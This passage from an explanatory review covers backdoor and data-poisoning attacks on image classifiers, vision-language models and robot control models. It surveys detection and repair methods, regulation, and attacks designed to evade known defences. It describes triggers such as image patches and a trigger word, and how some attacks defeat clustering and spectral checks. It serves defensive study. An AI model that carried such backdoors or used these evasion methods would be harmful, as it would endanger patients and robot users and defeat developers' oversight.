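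The team paired 30% of the recordings in two real-robot datasets with wrong instructions. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong instructions and raises few false alarms. MMPF scored 91.8% and 94.3% on the two datasets, and confident learning scored 66.8% and 78.3%. The next table shows how often robots succeeded after training on the cleaned data.

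| Tasks | No cleaning | Confident learning, relabelled | MMPF, relabelled | MMPF, flagged recordings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, such as picking up a mug (80 trials) | 73.8% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| Two-stage tasks with a bottle or mug (40 trials) | 62.5% | 60.0% | 77.5% | – |

Correcting the instructions worked better than deleting the recordings, because the robot can still learn how to move from a recording with the wrong instruction. The improvement from 73.8% to 90.0% is probably real, but 40 trials are too few to rule out chance for the two-stage tasks.

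MMPF might catch the poisoned demonstrations in the cup attack by Huang and colleagues, in which the instruction named one task and the arm did another. But nobody appears to have tried MMPF on that attack, which poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, whereas 30% of the instructions in this test were wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of tasks and several recordings of each, which datasets collected by volunteers often lack.

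Detecting the reversed movements in *State Backdoor* requires a different check, which compares the commands with the joint readings. If the attacker reversed the commands but left the joint readings unchanged, the check would show the arm moving against its commands. The slow drift in *SilentDrift* would be harder to detect because it starts near zero and could look like a small calibration error.

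### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

The US FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek approval for a device that contains software. The guidance is not binding, but it also explains the legal duties for devices that can connect to the internet. It recommends that manufacturers analyse how someone could attack the device, including through the supply chain, and list all its software components, which the law requires for internet-capable devices.

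The guidance's sections on general principles and security risk management mention AI only once, as an example of a device to which the general security objectives may apply. They contain no separate recommendation about training data. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a purchased dataset or a downloaded encoder as part of the supply chain, but this isn't explicit in those sections. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the February revision added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality rules.

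Other FDA documents deal with poisoning more directly. According to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, a draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025 lists poisoning first among seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect. In February 2026 the FDA added AAMI CR515, a report on the security of medical devices that use machine learning, to its list of recognised standards, according to Arnett. The report describes 15 types of threat, including manipulation of training data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Manufacturers can use a recognised standard to support an application but don't have to.

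The EU's AI Act is more specific about data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they source, collect, label and clean their data, and to examine it for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no particular check, so a developer could comply without searching for duplicates if another process were appropriate.

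The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also covers tampering with pretrained components, which would include inserting a backdoor into an encoder that others download.

Neither article applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act as adopted in 2024 listed the EU's medical device law in Annex I, so most medical AI would fall under the later date.

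Gibson and colleagues took their nine questions about data origins from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist with no legal force. The checklist depends on honest answers, so an author could still name a hospital that never supplied any data. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require reporting of data origins, which would let a developer see a gap in the documentation before downloading the files.

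## Tests of methods that use the trained model to find poison

Confident learning tends to miss a backdoor because the scoring model learns it along with the rest of the training data. Other methods look for signs of the learned backdoor in a model trained on the suspect data. The developer examines how the model represents its training records, how it responds to altered inputs, or which parts of an image it attends to.

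### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier may give the label "speed limit" both to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign that has a sticker on it, but it uses different features in each case. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the model uses to compute its answer.

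The developer runs every training record through the model and saves these activations. For each label separately, the developer compresses them to about ten numbers per record and splits the records into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each record to the nearer of two centres. Because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

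- **Size.** A poisoned class should split into a large cluster and a small one, and a clean class more evenly.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how far apart the clusters are, and it should be higher for a poisoned class.
- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed records. If it calls 3 of 100 "speed limit" images speed limits and 90 of them stop signs, the cluster is almost certainly poison.

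With 10% of the handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned records with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Retraining was the most reliable of the three tests. Cluster size could mislead, because a traffic sign class with 30% poison split 29 to 71, almost the same as the 30 to 70 split in two clean digit classes.

### Spectral signatures

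Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each record a score instead of sorting records into clusters. The developer takes the features h_i of all records with one label and subtracts their average h̄. The next step is to find the direction v, of length 1, in which the centred features vary most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

score_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

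Suppose five X-rays have the label "healthy", one of them is poisoned, and the model produces only two features for each.

| X-ray | Features | Minus the average, (3, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Clean B | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean C | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean D | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (9, 2) | (6, 0) | 36 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 46 for the first feature and 4 for the second, and the two features don't vary together. The direction of greatest variation is therefore v = (1, 0), and the poisoned X-ray scores nine times as high as any clean one. In a real network, v combines hundreds of features.

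Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ's are the groups' average features, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If an attacker poisons a quarter as many records, the distance that guarantees detection doubles.

The experiments added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, removed the records with the highest scores and retrained the network. In 9 of the 16 main tests, no poisoned images remained. Retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method did worst against the weakest backdoor, which had succeeded 74% of the time, and missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images. Confident learning, by contrast, does worst against strong backdoors.

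The developer also has to guess how many records are poisoned, because the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With ten classes and a guess of 250, it discards 3,750 records. If the guess is correct, at least 3,500 of the discarded records are clean, and in a medical dataset many of those could be unusual cases that the model needs.

### Both methods on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested the two methods on 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and on CIFAR-10. The poisoned X-rays showed pneumonia and a small white square but were labeled "normal". Each row of the table averages five training runs.

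| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Poison found by clustering | Spectral score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 81.1% |
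| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

The paper ranks spectral scores within each class before pooling the classes, so even perfect separation within the class would give about 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% on X-rays. The method's falling results on X-rays therefore don't mean that it was missing poison.

Clustering failed in the last row because half the class was poisoned, and the paper's version ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of a class, to avoid false alarms. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral score also failed, but the score's formula suggests a reason. When a class has equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, its average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and get similar scores.

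How well these methods work therefore depends on the poisoned share of a class, not of the whole dataset. If a collection of 100,000 scans includes 300 labeled with a rare disease and an attacker adds 250 poisoned scans with that label, only 0.25% of the collection is poisoned but 45% of the class is.

Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and it flagged none in the other three. It flagged no clean X-rays, but the test was favourable because the trigger was a bright square on tiny images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned features are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel.

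The same survey describes a check for clean-label poison that compares each record's label with the labels of the records whose features are most similar. The check works against attacks that give an image the features of another class, if most of those similar records are clean.

### Influence scores and data valuation

Clustering and spectral scores can run before anything has gone wrong. Influence scores start from a known mistake, such as an X-ray with pneumonia that the model called healthy, and estimate which training records caused it. Koh and Liang applied the idea to neural networks in 2017. If the developer removed record z from n training records, the loss on the X-ray x would change by about

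(1/n) × g_x · H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_x and g_z describe how the loss on x and on z responds to small changes in the weights, and H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. For a model with one weight, if g_x = 0.6, g_z = 0.5, H = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the change is 0.003. The investigator computes the loss with the wrong answer, "healthy", as the label. A record pushed the model towards the mistake if removing it would raise this loss.

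The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which describes deep networks poorly. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence scores often fail to identify the poison in such networks. Its method instead looks for training records whose influence drops sharply when the investigator transforms the misclassified image.

Data valuation asks how much each record contributes to the model's performance. The Shapley value, a common measure, is

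value(z) = average over subsets S of [V(S with z) − V(S)]

where V is the validation accuracy of a model trained on the subset. A mislabelled X-ray tends to lower accuracy and so gets a negative value. A backdoor record hardly changes accuracy on clean images, so its value is near zero, like that of a redundant clean record. Data valuation is therefore better suited to careless labels than to backdoors, unless the validation set happens to contain the trigger.

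### Testing the model and its inputs

A hospital that downloads a finished model can't examine the training records, but it can search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, takes each class t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. It adjusts a mask m (where to change the image) and a pattern p (what to put there) to minimise

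average loss of [(1 − m) × x + m × p] with label t, plus λ × size of m

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is suspect. Suppose the patches for five classes cover 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median size is 100 and the typical (median) deviation from it is 5. The usual rule multiplies this deviation by 1.48 and flags a class whose patch is more than two such units below the median. The last class is about 12 units below.

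That rule can't work for a model with only two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "healthy", because the median lies halfway between the two patch sizes and each size is always about 0.7 units from it. A tester would need patch sizes from comparable clean models instead.

Neural Cleanse also assumes a small, fixed trigger, which excludes *FIBA*'s change to the shading of the whole image. The method did poorly in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Finding a small patch doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, since *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that act like triggers in normally trained models.

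STRIP, also from 2019, checks each input as it arrives. It blends the new image with a number of clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary X-ray should get different answers depending on the image blended into it, whereas a strong trigger forces the same answer every time. STRIP measures this with entropy, which for two classes is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 0.06 when p = 0.01, so a low average across the blends suggests a trigger. STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending and working on any image. It could raise false alarms if nearly all the clean images are healthy, because a healthy X-ray blended with other healthy X-rays would also get consistent predictions.

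Another way to check an input is to ask a different model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, use a general vision-language model, which scores how well an image fits each class name. Their system, PRISM, compares its score for the suspect model's answer with its highest score for any other class:

Δ = exp(score of the suspect's answer − highest other score)

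If the suspect model classifies an image as a truck and the second model scores truck at 2 and plane at 5, Δ is 0.05. If the scores are reversed, Δ is 20. PRISM keeps the suspect model's prediction when Δ is high and otherwise uses the second model's. It adjusts its threshold and its representation of each class as images arrive, so it needs no labelled data. In tests with 17 datasets and 11 attacks, PRISM cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1%.

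This works only if the second model is clean and good at the task. A general model that reads X-rays poorly would often disagree with a good classifier, and PRISM would then replace correct answers with worse ones. Abtahi and colleagues' MEDLEY proposal avoids this problem by comparing several medical models, but those models are more likely to share training data and therefore to contain the same poison.

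Subgroup testing compares error rates by sex, age, scanner or clinic. It makes no assumption about how the attacker changed the model, and it can find both deliberate and accidental faults. But testing many groups produces false alarms. With 40 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two will look suspicious by chance, so the tester should check any finding on new images.

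### Image regions that seize the model's attention

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and assign a weight, called attention, to each patch and each word of the instruction. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger draws attention away from the words. When they spread the attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still visible.

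Their defence, CleanSight, divides the model's attention to the image by its attention to the prompt in the middle layers. It compares the result with values from clean images and, if the difference is unusually large, makes the model ignore the patches with the most attention. A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean images, as they suggest, falsely flags about 1% of them. CleanSight outperformed earlier defences that alter pixels, but in the tests half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the images were everyday photographs. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defence that sets the suspicious patches' features to zero.

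Two defences apply this idea to robots. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced one of them, Bera. It first learns the normal range of patch features from successful runs. During operation, it flags patches outside this range that also receive high attention in the model's deeper layers. A separate network fills in those patches from the surrounding image, and the robot acts on the repaired image.

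Bera was tested on real robots with two VLAs and four tasks: grasping a can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The poisoning rate was 30%, and the trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. Without a defence, the robots made the attacker's unsafe movement in 90% to 97% of triggered trials. Bera reduced this to between 3% and 13%, compared with 20% to 63% for the best earlier defence overall. With Bera, task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

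Even when Bera prevented the unsafe movement, the robot didn't always make the right one. With Bera, robots using one of the VLAs completed the intended task in an average of 74% of trials with a trigger, compared with 86% without one. Bera was also less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene than a checkerboard.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) uses attention only to suggest where a trigger might be. It monitors how uncertain the model is about each patch. Under the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks, this uncertainty became unusually uniform across the image. When a score based on this and related signs exceeds the level seen in clean runs, TrustVLA covers candidate regions one by one. It paints over a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal. If covering any of the regions fails to do so, it reports a problem instead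 of continuing.

The table gives the share of tasks completed. The simulation rows average four groups of LIBERO tasks with 500 trials each, and the real-arm rows have 30 trials per condition.

| Test | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | TrustVLA, no trigger | TrustVLA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, BadVLA | 97.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Simulation, INFUSE | 96.0% | 0% | 95.7% | 93.7% |
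| Real arm, strawberries into a bowl | 57% | 3% | – | 50% |
| Real arm, stacking blocks | 93% | 3% | – | 80% |

In simulation, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 runs and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. False alarms are more likely when the user has little clean data for calibration. In a separate test on stored features, the false alarm rate was 17% with five clean samples and 2.5% with forty. For the real robot arm, the paper compares recovery with the undefended robot's normal success rate, so it is unknown whether the defence harms normal operation.

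The two robot papers share several researchers, so neither is an independent check on the other. Both defences work only if they have access to the model's internal values and the trigger occupies a limited part of the image. In the LIBERO tests, TrustVLA could cover at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image. Neither defence would probably stop the "!Imperio" trigger word or the starting position in *State Backdoor*, because there is no patch to remove.

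### Attacks designed against a known defence

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies defences partly by the access and trust they require. The next table also lists each method's assumptions about the poison.

| Method | Needs | Trigger | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training data and activations | Gives poisoned records distinct features | A minority of their class |
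| Spectral signatures | The same, plus a guess at the number poisoned | Shifts features strongly in one direction | Well under half of their class |
| Influence scores | Training data, weights and a known mistake | Any, once someone has seen its effect | Any number |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean images | Small and fixed | Enough to plant the backdoor |
| STRIP | Model outputs and some clean images | Survives blending and works on any image | Enough to plant the backdoor |
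| Independent model | A clean model that is good at the task | Has no effect on the second model | Enough to plant the backdoor |
| Subgroup testing | Test images with recorded characteristics | None, or one present in the test images | Enough to harm the subgroup |
| Bera, TrustVLA | Internal values and clean runs | Visible and confined to part of the image | Enough to plant the backdoor |

An attacker who knows which method the developer uses can try to violate its assumption. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for someone who controlled only the data to get around activation clustering. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose features were close to those of the target class. The paper tested the spectral method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Even with the poisoned class identified in advance and 135 images flagged, the method found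 none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) designed attacks to evade methods that look for separate groups of features, including clustering and spectral signatures.

Defenders reply that an attacker would have to evade several checks at once. If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks pass both. But checks with similar assumptions tend to fail together. The paper that tested both methods on chest X-rays also averaged their scores. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the average did no better than the spectral score alone. Combining a search for altered copies, a subgroup test and an independent model would probably work better because they share fewer assumptions, though each adds false alarms.

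Fu and colleagues make a similar argument for TrustVLA. To evade it, an attacker would have to keep the model's uncertainty normal, avoid leaving any region that TrustVLA could identify by covering it, preserve normal performance and still make the robot fail. They tried training a backdoored model to imitate clean uncertainty, and TrustVLA detected the trigger in all 100 runs. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one group of tasks and one evasion technique, which the defenders chose themselves. Of the defences covered here, only certified training comes with a guarantee.

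### What to do after a finding

A developer who finds suspicious records should keep copies of the data, model and access logs before changing anything, because they may need them to work out how the poison got in. The simplest repair is to delete the records and retrain, which worked well in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tran and colleagues. Correcting the labels can be faster and keeps scarce images. After poisoning a third of a digit dataset, Chen and colleagues relabelled the poison and continued training on those records. Error rates fell from 31%–35% to 0%–1.6%. This took 14 passes through the corrected records, instead of 80 passes through the full dataset.

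Retraining can fail if the developer has found only part of the poison. If an attacker added 500 images and the developer removes 300, the remaining 200 may be enough to plant the backdoor again. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses this problem with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. The method uses the poisoned records that the developer has found to remove the trigger's effect as a whole. It lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier unlearning method.

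Unlearning is unreliable even when the developer knows every poisoned record. *MUBox* (2025) tested this easier case with flipped labels and backdoors and found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting. One method maintained the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

Other repairs need a small set of clean images but no knowledge of the poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these repairs on everyday photographs and traffic signs, using a clean set 5% the size of the training data. It compared each class's accuracy before and after repair, but only for repairs that had reduced the attack success rate to 10% or less.

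| Images | Repair method | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | ANP | −1.9 points | 52 points |
| Photographs, 100 classes | D3 | +0.7 points | 25 points |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | I-BAU | +0.7 points | 25 points |

A car maker that checked only attack success and overall accuracy would have accepted the traffic sign repair, although the model had become much worse at recognising one kind of sign. Different repairs usually damaged different classes, so a developer can't know in advance which classes to check. The photograph collection has only 100 test images per class, so some of the smaller losses in the study may be due to chance, but a loss of 52 points is too large for that.

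A backdoor can also return after a model is repaired, as happened with several models in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone could be reactivated. The developer should therefore test the repaired model on every class and important subgroup, with the trigger if it is known, and repeat the tests after each update.

The last task is to find every model built on the poisoned data. The remedy depends on how each model used that data. A hospital that trained a classifier on a frozen, poisoned encoder needs a clean encoder and a new classifier. A smaller model distilled from a poisoned one needs to be retrained with a clean teacher. If the poisoned model labelled scans or generated images for another dataset, someone has to check those records too.

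Such a recall is feasible only if developers record the exact versions of the datasets and models they used. The file fingerprints described earlier could identify those versions, and a public notice could list the affected ones. No published study appears to have tested how many dependent models a recall would reach. Public repositories don't always give even a basic warning, as when Kaggle removed the stroke photographs.
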